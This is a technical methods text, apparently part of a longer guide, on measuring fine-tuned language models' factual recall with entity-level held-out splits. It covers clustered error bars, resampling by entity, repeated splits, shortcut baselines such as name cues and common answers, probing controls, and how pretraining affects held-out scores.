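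For the 200 held-out people with five questions each, the same correlation of 0.3 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 questions to about 455. The 95% interval around a score of 60% widens from ±3.0 to ±4.5 points. Writing ten questions about each person would raise the effective size only to about 540, while using 400 people with five questions each would raise it to about 910. With 200 people, the effective size cannot exceed 200 / 0.3, or about 670, however many questions the team writes.

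The correlation varies so much between benchmarks that a team has to measure it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. By the formula above, those increases imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on industrial maintenance, the correlation among questions built from the same rule was about 0.9. With around 45 questions per rule, the benchmark was only about as precise as 130 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

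Gupta's intervals treat purchases as independent, and he warns that this makes them too narrow for splits with repeated text. The warning also applies to the grouped split, because grouping keeps rows with the same description together in the test set, and a model that reads only the description gives them all the same answer. DistilBERT's lead over the word-based system on Washington's grouped split would still be clear with much wider intervals, but its 0.7-point lead over the embedding system in California might not be.

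### Resampling whole entities

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing imitation test sets from the real one. To account for related questions, the team draws people, not questions:

1. Draw 200 people at random from the 200 held-out people, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Include all five answers about a person each time that person comes up.
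3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the 95% interval.

*It's All Training* resampled its 500 entities instead of individual facts, because resampling facts would have exaggerated the amount of evidence. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) makes clear that resampling by group doesn't change the score itself, in which every question keeps the same weight. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling groups of six related comparisons instead of single ones widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python function that resamples groups.

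For plain accuracy, Miller's formula gives a similar answer without resampling. It sums the differences between each entity's scores and the overall average, squares each entity's total, and adds up the squares. It then divides the square root of that sum by *n*, the total number of scores, to get the standard error.

To compare a fine-tuned model with its untuned version, the team should use the same draws of people for both and compute the interval for the difference. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) points out that the comparison depends on how many answers change. Suppose fine-tuning corrects 60 of the 1,000 answers and makes 40 others wrong, for a gain of two percentage points. An exact test of 60 against 40 gives a *p*-value of about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test assumes that the 100 changes are independent, so the evidence is weaker if a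 few people account for most of them.

None of this works well with very few entities. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for grouping. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 or fewer questions in related groups and found that such standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. A team with 20 held-out companies could use such a model, though holding out more would be better.

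### Repeating the split and the training

An entity-level bootstrap measures how much one trained model's score depends on which people are in the test set. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if the team trained the model again. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states this limit for its own intervals.

Scores can vary widely between training runs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa ten times on the same data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On one dataset the mean accuracy was 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote. Each of Gupta's DistilBERT scores comes from a single run, which is another reason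 not to rely on a lead of 0.7 points.

The choice of the 200 held-out people is random as well, so the team should repeat the split with several seeds and fine-tune a new model each time. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over *K* splits as

σ²/*K* + (*K* − 1)τ/*K*,

where σ² is now the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. A common approximation sets τ to the test share times σ². With a 20% test share, five splits then reduce the variance to 36% of σ², and 20 splits reduce it to 24%. It can't fall below 20%, because every split reuses the same 1,000 people. In practice more splits may help more than this suggests. On real data, Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits could reduce the noise from a limited test set as much as a test set about 11 times as large.

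The team should report the score from each split, along with the mean and standard deviation. Because the splits share people, it should not divide the standard deviation by √*K* and call the result a standard error. Under the same approximation, that figure would be too small by a factor of 1.5 with five splits and about 2.4 with 20. Changing the training seed along with the split requires no extra runs, and the spread then reflects both sources of variation. To tell them apart, the team has to train several times on at least one split.

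## What a model can exploit when no entity is shared

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in the invented dataset were born in the United States. A model that answers "United States" to every birth-country question scores about 60% on the 200 held-out people without using any information about them. An entity-level split can't prevent this. In a random test set of 200, the share born in the United States will usually lie between 54% and 66%.

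The constant answer also makes higher scores look better than they are. Suppose a model knows the birth country of a share *k* of the people and answers "United States" for everyone else. If its knowledge doesn't depend on the country, its score is

*s* = *k* + 0.6(1 − *k*), so *k* = (*s* − 0.6) / 0.4.

A score of 70% then means that the model can identify the right country for only 25% of the people, and a score of 80% means 50%. A simple remedy is to compute accuracy for each country separately and average the results. With 20 countries in the test set, a model that always names the same country then scores 5%.

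### Keeping the answers apart as well

A stricter split separates answers as well as subjects, so if "Sweden" is a correct test answer to the birth-country question, it is never a correct training answer to it. Lewis and colleagues point out that when a test answer occurs in training, a classifier that only chooses among the training answers could get the question right. On new questions from WebQuestions, the fine-tuned T5-11B was right 44.5% of the time when the answer occurred in training and 22.0% when it didn't. BART scored 20.7% and 1.6%.

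Separating the answers makes the most common training answer useless at test time, but it has drawbacks. All 600 people born in the United States must go on the same side of the split. A model may also learn in fine-tuning that "Sweden" is never right and then avoid it even for people it could previously identify as Swedish, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The split also leaves other cues in place, so a pretrained model can still guess "Sweden" from the name Astrid Lindgren.

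### Predicting facts from other facts

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured how much a model can learn from facts about other entities. It used LAMA, a test of the facts a pretrained language model holds. Each question is a sentence with a one-word gap for the model to fill, such as "Dante was born in ...". The questions cover 41 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,000 facts each.

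BERT, an early pretrained language model, got 31.1% right with handwritten sentences. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses training facts to search for better wordings, reached 42.2%. Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words around the subject with lists of numbers, which it adjusts on 800 training facts per relation while leaving BERT unchanged. It raised the score to 48.6%.

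No training fact appears in the test. Each relation also has its own prompt, so for a relation with one answer per subject, such as place of birth, the training and test subjects are different people. It therefore seemed safe to assume that training could only help BERT produce what it already knew, since learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born.

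Two simple classifiers with no pretraining showed that the assumption was wrong. One always gave the relation's most common training answer and got 17.3% of the test right. The other, naive Bayes, also counted which words in a subject's name appeared with which answers, and got 24.6%. When asked which organisation a body belongs to, naive Bayes scored 59.6%, against 2.2% for the constant answer, apparently because it learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On manufacturers it scored 62.0% against 8.9%, since a name like "BMW M Coupe" contains the answer.

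Zhong and colleagues then ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random parameters. Such a copy holds no facts, so any correct answer must come from the training data. On a slightly reduced version of the test, the random copy got 19.9% right and the pretrained BERT got 50.8%. With fine-tuning instead of OptiPrompt, the random copy got 19.8% and the pretrained BERT 51.9%. Randomly initialised copies of three other models scored between 19.6% and 21.4% after fine-tuning.

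AutoPrompt got 0% with the random copy, but it may still exploit patterns in the training answers. Its prompts for six relations made the pretrained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every test question.

The averages hide large differences between relations. The table's last column gives the part of the random copy's score that comes from the most common training answer.

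| Relation | BERT, hand-written prompt | BERT, OptiPrompt | Random copy, fine-tuned | From the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 86.8 | 60.5 | 60.1 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.3 | 70.2 | 8.8 |
| Occupation | 0.6 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 6.8 |
| Citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

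OptiPrompt gains 61 points on continents, but the answer to 72% of those questions is "Antarctica", and the random copy scores 72.3% by always answering "Antarctica", so most of the gain is not evidence of knowledge. On citizenship, OptiPrompt gains 47 points and the random copy scores only 10.1%, so most of the gain is probably elicitation. The hand-written prompt, "is ... citizen", tends to produce words like "Danish", while the correct answers are country names. For place of birth, the assumption about Dante and Donne is nearly correct, since training facts reveal little about the test answers, and OptiPrompt gains nothing.

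Zhong and colleagues also divided the test questions by difficulty. About 31% are "easy", meaning that naive Bayes or one of two randomly initialised BERTs could answer them after training. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy questions and by 2.4 points on the rest. OptiPrompt beat them by 34.1 and 8.7 points. So almost all of AutoPrompt's apparent success at drawing out knowledge was on questions that a model can answer without that knowledge. The division isn't perfect, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. BERT may know many of the easy facts, and some hard ones may be predictable in ways the three models missed.

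### Names as evidence

Naive Bayes had to learn its name cues from the training facts, but a pretrained model already has many of them. *E-BERT* (2019) points out that BERT guesses people's native languages from their names, and introduces a version of LAMA that leaves out questions whose answer appears in the subject's name. This version also leaves out questions about people when BERT links the first name or surname to the correct answer. For example, if BERT links "Jean" to French, it could correctly answer a question about the actor Jean Marais's native language from his name alone.

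Zhong and colleagues report that on this version, BERT with hand-written prompts fell from 31.1% to 21.8%, below the 23.8% scored by a constant answer. OptiPrompt fell from 48.6% to 38.4%. These drops probably overstate how much BERT relied on names, because the filter also removes facts that BERT may simply know.

A model can answer consistently and still be relying on a cue such as the subject's name. Saynova and colleagues call an answer confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. They collected 9,224 confident answers from Llama 2 13B about people who don't exist, each traceable to a single such cue. They also examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it answered correctly. In 510 cases the model had probably relied on such cues, and in 365 the subject was too obscure for memorisation to be likely.

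A name can hint at the answer even when it isn't the name of the fact's subject. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions such as which official language a person should use on paperwork, where the answer depends on a country mentioned earlier. It uses an invented name for the person because a real one could itself hint at a language.

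### Fixed wordings and shared sources

When every person gets the same five questions, the wording of each question also becomes a cue. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by hiding the subject and having a larger version of BERT complete sentences like "... was born in ...". In more than half of the relations, how often BERT gave each answer without the subject correlated at over 0.6 with how often it gave that answer with the subject.

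They also built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most common answers cover 48% of the questions in LAMA but only 8% in the new test. BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52% of the questions in the new test, down from 58% in LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Some of that drop may reflect more obscure subjects, since a balanced test needs more rare answers, but obscurity alone wouldn't explain why BERT kept giving the same few answers.

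A prompt that fits the question less well can even score higher. For the place where somebody worked, "was born in" scored 40.3% and "used to work in" scored 11.0%, because the answers produced by "was born in" happened to match the test's answers more closely. Very small changes in wording can also shift a model's answers. Zhong and colleagues found that adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although the correct share was 27.3%.

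Source documents can also reveal answers for held-out people. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 biographies come from a dictionary of Swedish writers with its own abbreviations and layout, and 40 of these people are in training. A model can learn to associate this layout with "Sweden" and give that answer for the other ten. A shared document can also state a held-out person's answer directly. This is a risk in IRC-Bench, where entities on both sides of the split can come from the same documents. The protein dataset of Elangovan and her co-authors showed how much shared text can matter even without names. A team can check whether sources predict answers by scoring a baseline that gives the most common training answer for each source. If that baseline does well, the team should split the data by source as well as by person.

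### Similar entities on opposite sides

Models represent similar entities with similar vectors, so a label learned for one entity can carry over to others like it. The extreme case is two forms of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog". *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains classifiers on a language model's internal vectors for words, and its main split can put one form in the training set and the other in the test set. The study therefore repeats the test with all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

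A model can also exploit similarity between different words. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) returned to the task of judging whether one word names a category that includes another, using classifiers that took the two word vectors side by side. When the training and test sets had no words in common, performance did not fall dramatically, as it had in the 2015 study that named lexical memorisation. Shwartz and her co-authors think the amount of training data may explain the difference. The earlier study discarded about half of the pairs and trained on half of the rest, while theirs discarded about 30% and trained on roughly 90% of the rest.

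These classifiers could not have memorised the test words, but they may not have learned to compare two words. Shwartz and her co-authors suggest the classifiers had learned which regions of the vector space contain typical category words. "Device" was in the training set and "appliance" in the test set, and their vectors are close together. A classifier that has learned to label pairs as positive when one word's vector is near that of "device" will do the same for "appliance", whatever the other word is.

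To test how far the classifiers ignored the other word, the researchers added 139 false pairs made by swapping categories, such as "rifle" with "animal" and "salmon" with "weapon". The best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision among its 100 most confident answers fell from 0.995 to 0.575, while that of an untrained measure that compares the two words directly rose from 0.818 to 0.882. The explanation in terms of regions predicts that classifiers trained on separate vocabularies would have the same fault, but this test doesn't prove it because it used an ordinary random split.

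*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in language models. The researchers continued pretraining Pythia and OLMo 2 models on text that included facts about eight invented entities in a hidden family tree, where closer relatives shared more properties. The text stated one extra property for a single entity, and the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to that property for the entity's nearest relative. The models extended it to the relative more readily than they extended properties of distant entities. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties.

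The result shows that a training fact about one entity can change a model's answers about another. However, the relative was not strictly a held-out entity, since its other properties were in the training text, and the experiment used continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning. With the same amount of data, the effect was weaker in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts fast enough to rely less on categories.

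### Holding out whole categories

One way to measure the role of similarity is to make the test set progressively less similar to the training set. Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, did this with 1,854 kinds of object, such as cats, strawberries and chairs. For each of 211 attributes, such as having four legs, they trained a linear classifier on some objects and tested it on others. The input was a representation of each object from one of four vision models, so the results may not carry over to language models.

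They compared five splits. The scores are F1 above what random guessing would earn, and each range covers the four models.

| Split | What stays together | Score | Correlation with category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 40.0–45.0 | 0.37 |
| Pairs chosen by ChatGPT-4o | Near-synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", all in training | 38.2–43.7 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | Objects with the closest lookalikes, all in training | 36.9–42.8 | 0.36 |
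| Clusters | Groups of similar objects found by an algorithm | 34.3–39.9 | 0.12 |
| Categories | Hand-labelled categories such as containers | 25.1–33.2 | 0.06 |

The random split is already an entity-level split, because each kind of object appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Holding out whole categories lowered the scores by a further 10 to 18 points.

The last column measures reliance on taxonomy. For each attribute, Fircă and colleagues found the category with the largest share of the objects that have that attribute. This share is high for four-legged things, most of which are mammals, and lower for striped things, which include both zebras and bees. They then correlated this share with the classifier's score across all attributes. A high correlation means that classifiers do best on attributes concentrated in one category, which suggests that they recognise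 the category instead of the attribute.

The ChatGPT-4o pairs barely changed the correlation, probably because they covered only 12% of the objects and did not address looser similarities. Splitting by cluster removed most of the correlation and lowered scores by 5 to 9 points. It is a good choice for a team with no category labels, which could cluster its 1,000 people by their biographies. Splitting by whole category gave the lowest scores, but these are harder to interpret. Categories are so large that the training and test sets are hard to balance, and if nearly every object with an attribute is in one held-out category, the classifier has few examples of that attribute to learn from.

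### Random answers as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a classifier trained on a language model's internal state finds information there or just memorises the training words. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a classifier can score well only by memorising the labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

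A linear classifier trained to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early pretrained model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

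Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table, so choosing classifiers for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They ask why anyone should punish memorisation, which people also need in order to learn words. They prefer to take the strongest classifier available and remove information from its input. The gain is

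*G* = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label *T*, *R* is the full input and *c*(*R*) is the reduced one. For parts of speech in English, about 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained when the classifier got only the word itself, and 0.23 bits when it got BERT's representation of the word in its sentence. The sentence therefore added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports later work showing that the two kinds of control are almost equivalent.

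For an entity-level split, much of this dispute falls away. If a share *o* of the test examples concern entities from training, and a constant guess is right with probability *c*, the highest expected score on a control task is about

*o* + (1 − *o*)*c*.

Under the random split of the invented dataset, *o* is 99.8%, so a model that memorises well could score nearly 100% even though the answers are random. Under the entity-level split, *o* is zero and the score falls to *c*, however well the model memorises. A higher score would suggest that the team missed some duplicates. But a control score at chance doesn't rule out that a model exploits names, wordings or similarity in the real data, because giving every person a random answer removes those cues along with the real facts. A test for similarity needs one random answer per category, such as the animal Mehri and Schütze gave each continent.

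Pimentel and colleagues' approach is more useful here. A team can fine-tune the same model on the names alone, or on the questions without the names, and see how much the rest of the input adds.

### Which control finds which shortcut

| Shortcut | Control that detects it | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers | Most common training answer to each question | Guesses that vary with the person |
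| Names | Naive Bayes on the names; questions about invented people | Cues that work only for certain real names |
| Wording | The same questions with the subject hidden; a test set with equally common answers | Cues that need both the wording and the name |
| Shared sources | Most common training answer for each source; a split by source | Sources that the team didn't record |
| Similar entities | Nearest neighbour; a split by cluster or category | Similarity that the chosen measure doesn't capture |
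| Duplicate entities | Random answers for each entity | Every other shortcut in the table |

A randomly initialised copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same data, covers several rows at once, but it gives only a minimum estimate of what the pretrained model can exploit. The copy can learn that "football" goes with FIFA, but it can't learn that Kye Ji-Su sounds Korean unless the training set has enough Korean names. A pretrained model has that association before fine-tuning.

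The baseline scores should not be added together, because a model could often reach the same answer in several ways. For example, if John Smith was born in the United States, a model could easily guess his birthplace from his name or by giving the most common answer. The controls show how many questions the model could have answered without having learned anything about the person, but not how it actually answered them.

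### When a regularity is part of the skill

A good model should arguably use such regularities. It should know, for example, that the answer to "In what country was she born?" must be a country. Cao and colleagues found that solved examples in the prompt helped BERT mainly by showing what type of answer to give. Among answers of the right type, the correct one rose or fell in rank more or less at random. Knowing the answer type is useful, but it isn't knowledge of the person. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an untuned one that gets a few solved examples controls for most of the gain from learning the answer type. When a passage contains only one date, however, a model can answer a question that asks for a date by knowing the type alone, as sometimes happened in the test of unseen relations by Levy and colleagues.

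Whether a model should rely on other regularities depends on whether they will still hold when people use it. A model filling in a product catalogue can soundly infer the manufacturer from the name "BMW M Coupe", so a shop has no reason to remove such names from its test. It is also reasonable to infer facts about sparrows from facts about robins. Answer frequencies are less dependable. If only 20% of a service's users ask about people born in the United States, always answering "United States" will be right 20% of the time, though it scored 60% in the test.

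Name cues are likely to work on average but fail for the same people every time. Suppose the names of 170 of the 200 held-out people suggest the right country. A model that uses only names scores 85%, but it gets all of the other 30 wrong, many of whom may be immigrants or their children. Zhong and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict facts is likely to learn stereotypes of this kind. A team that considers name cues legitimate should still report the score on those 30 people separately, because their names don't help and a correct answer requires the fact itself.

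## When the held-out entities were in the pretraining text

Held-out entities are rarely new to the model. Teams tend to build their entity lists from the same public sources that developers use for pretraining, so the pretraining data probably included text about Astrid Lindgren, for example, whether she is in the training set or the test set.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how many facts models retain from pretraining text. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 language models the article text that comes before each fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually completed it correctly, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the leading models, had stored 95–98% of the facts. For models like these, choosing obscure entities makes little difference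 to whether the facts are stored. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Small models store much less. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had stored 15% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had stored 77%.

### How a score can rise without new knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly because it knows the answer and manages to produce it, or because it guesses well. So

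accuracy = P(known) × P(produced | known) + P(unknown) × P(lucky guess).

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the 1,000 questions about held-out people, produces half of the answers it knows, and never guesses correctly. It scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to interpret the questions and what form an answer should take, so it produces 95% of the answers it knows. Its score rises to 0.4 × 0.95 = 38%. The entire gain comes from elicitation, because the model has learned nothing new about these people.

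When questions come without a passage, any gain on an entity-level split almost certainly comes from the model producing more of the facts it learned in pretraining or guessing better, because the fine-tuning data can add almost no facts about the held-out people. If fine-tuning also taught the model enough about common answers and names to guess correctly on 30% of the questions whose answers it had not learned in pretraining, which make up 60% of the total, the score would rise by another 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 points, to 56%.

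Leading models still have room for gains of this kind. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. For example, two questions asked where a band played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at that venue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately.

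In the same study, Gemini-3-Pro's lower recall of facts from less-visited articles came mostly from production rather than storage. The model recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited articles and 63.3% of those from the least-visited ones. Multiplied by the shares it had stored, these rates come to 84% and 60% of all facts. About 21 points of that 24-point gap come from stored facts the model couldn't recall, and the other 3 come from facts it hadn't stored.

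When allowed to write out their reasoning before answering, models designed to do so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The models had no further training in between, so most of the recovered answers were probably already in them. However, the size of the recall gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four, so a somewhat inconsistent model will appear to have many stored facts it can't recall.

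### One hundred thousand invented people

The experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li mentioned earlier shows how much a held-out score can depend on the pretraining text. Each of their invented people has a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. Each biography has six sentences, one per fact, and each sentence has about 50 possible wordings. The employer determines the work city, but the other five facts are random, so none of them helps predict another.

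Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned them on six questions about each of 50,000 of those people, and tested them on the other 50,000. The pretraining text therefore included every held-out person and every fact in the test. Allen-Zhu and Li varied only how that text presented the facts.

| Pretraining text | Accuracy on held-out people |
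|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies each, varied wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies each, varied wording, shuffled order | 96.6% |
| One biography each, fixed order, with the training questions mixed in | 86.6% |

The model in the first row had learned its pretraining text. Given the beginning of a biography, it predicted the first word or word fragment of each fact with over 99% accuracy. With full fine-tuning, it also answered almost every question about the training people. Yet its accuracy on the held-out people was only 9.7%, and more than half of that came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. A model more than five times as large, pretrained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better, and neither did any of the many fine-tuning settings that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

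Shuffling the sentences helped even without new wordings. Accuracy was 4.4% when the pretraining text had one shuffled biography per person and 70% when it had five shuffled copies of the same sentences.

The last row describes mixed training, in which the model is trained on everyone's biographies together with questions about half the people, with no separate fine-tuning. With only one biography per person, this gets most of the benefit of varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to studying to pass a test. The model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later became able to answer questions about the others.

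The two models scored 9.7% and 96.6% because they were pretrained on different text. The split, the questions and the fine-tuning were the same for both. Testing on an entity-level split doesn't show this difference in pretraining, so a team that saw only the scores might conclude that one model had overfitted and the other had learned a skill that carries over to new people.

### Where the model stores a fact

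To find out what the varied biographies had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal state of the pretrained models. They used the probes to test whether facts in a biography could be predicted before the model reached them in the text.

With one fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned the employer as the continuation of all the preceding text, including the person's birth date, birth city and university. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out most of that text. This also explains the better result for birth dates, which came right after the name in every biography.

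With five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Because the order of the facts varied, the name was the only dependable cue, and the model had attached the facts to it. In a second test, the model saw only the name, and a probe's accuracy in predicting the facts closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions about held-out people.

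The formula therefore needs a definition of "known". Both models knew nearly everything if it means that a model can recite the fact in its original context, though they differed in how much they could produce. But if it means that a model can retrieve the fact from the name, the model trained on fixed biographies knew very little, so fine-tuning had little to elicit.

Real text about famous people comes in many wordings and orders, so facts about them should be easy to elicit. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggests that facts about obscure people can become easy to elicit too. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining text and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by a language model, it rose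 from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the celebrity text probably has to resemble the other biographies. A team therefore can't assume that a model is unable to recall a held-out person just because little has been written about them.

### Recalling a fact and using it

Many tasks require the model to recall a fact and then use it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could recall nearly every held-out person's birth date and 98% of their fields of study. They fine-tuned these models to answer questions such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, again using different people for training and testing. Some models learned to answer immediately, while others also learned to write the relevant fact first. For fields of study, they invented a ranking that the model had to learn.

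| Question | Training people | Guessing | Answers at once | Writes the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than another person? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Field of study ranked above another person's? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The formula for accuracy fits these results well. With 10,000 people in the training set, the model that wrote down the birth month first got the month right 91% of the time. If it always applied the even-month rule correctly when it had the right month and guessed otherwise, it would score 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5%, compared with its actual score of 94.2%.

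The models also failed almost completely on reversed questions, which asked them to name a person from a birth date, university and employer. Fine-tuning on these questions for half the people didn't help with the other half unless the pretraining text had put facts before the name. Leading models now do much better on reversed questions, perhaps because real text often states a fact in both directions. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts on reversed questions and 82.9% on direct ones.

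A low score on held-out people therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to learn the task. The model that scored 53.9% on fields of study had access to nearly all the facts, and a model with the same pretraining learned the ranking well enough to score 99.6% when it wrote the facts down. A team with a task like this should have the model state the fact before answering and score the two steps separately.

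### Memorise first, fine-tune later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, reproduced this division of labour in models that already had ordinary pretraining. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who somebody's mother is or who wrote a book. They first had a model memorise the facts as pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. They then fine-tuned it on 50 of the facts, phrased as normal questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested it on the other 50, which it had seen only with the meaningless symbol.

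One pass through the 50 fine-tuning examples raised the average probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the correct answer on held-out facts from 0.18 to 0.79. The model had learned from the examples what the symbol stood for and could then use everything it had memorised with that symbol. For the relation between books and authors, Wu and colleagues also varied how many times the model saw the facts in the first stage, but kept the fine-tuning the same.

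| Passes in the first stage | Held-out facts, fine-tuning wording | Held-out facts, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The held-out score rose from 38% to 100% with no change to the fine-tuning data. After 20 passes, fine-tuning eight times on a single example was enough for the model to correctly answer all the other questions in the same wording and 76% of those in new wordings.

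By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not use facts from a single fixed biography. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues put each answer directly after the name and the symbol. The model had no other facts to use as cues, so it had to connect the answer to the name.

Fine-tuning can also make it harder for a model to produce facts it learned in pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pretrained models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people who were not in the pretraining text. Within a few hundred training steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented the loss. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this loss. So if a team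 fine-tunes a model on obscure people absent from its pretraining text, its score on well-known held-out people may fall, even though they are easier than the obscure ones.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, the study of gene-function identifiers, found both effects in one model. Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each identifier. Of the held-out terms that the model normally got wrong, only 40 had at least one correct sample, and these included nearly all of the 22 that later became correct. But the model already knew 43 identifiers before fine-tuning, 21 of them for held-out terms, and it got 24 of the 43 wrong at some point during fine-tuning. The risk of such an error was about ten times as high for held-out terms as for those in the training set. Counting only the 22 newly correct terms therefore overstates the net gain.

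### Entities first met in fine-tuning

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied what happens when a model first encounters an entity in fine-tuning and then has to use it in another task. The model was small and identified cities only by code numbers. It learned seven tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. It was never given coordinates, but Park could read a fairly accurate world map from its internal state.

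He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, by fine-tuning on one task at a time. The training data also included examples from pretraining and a small set of examples to elicit the other tasks. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the Atlantis cities to a considerable extent in all the tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

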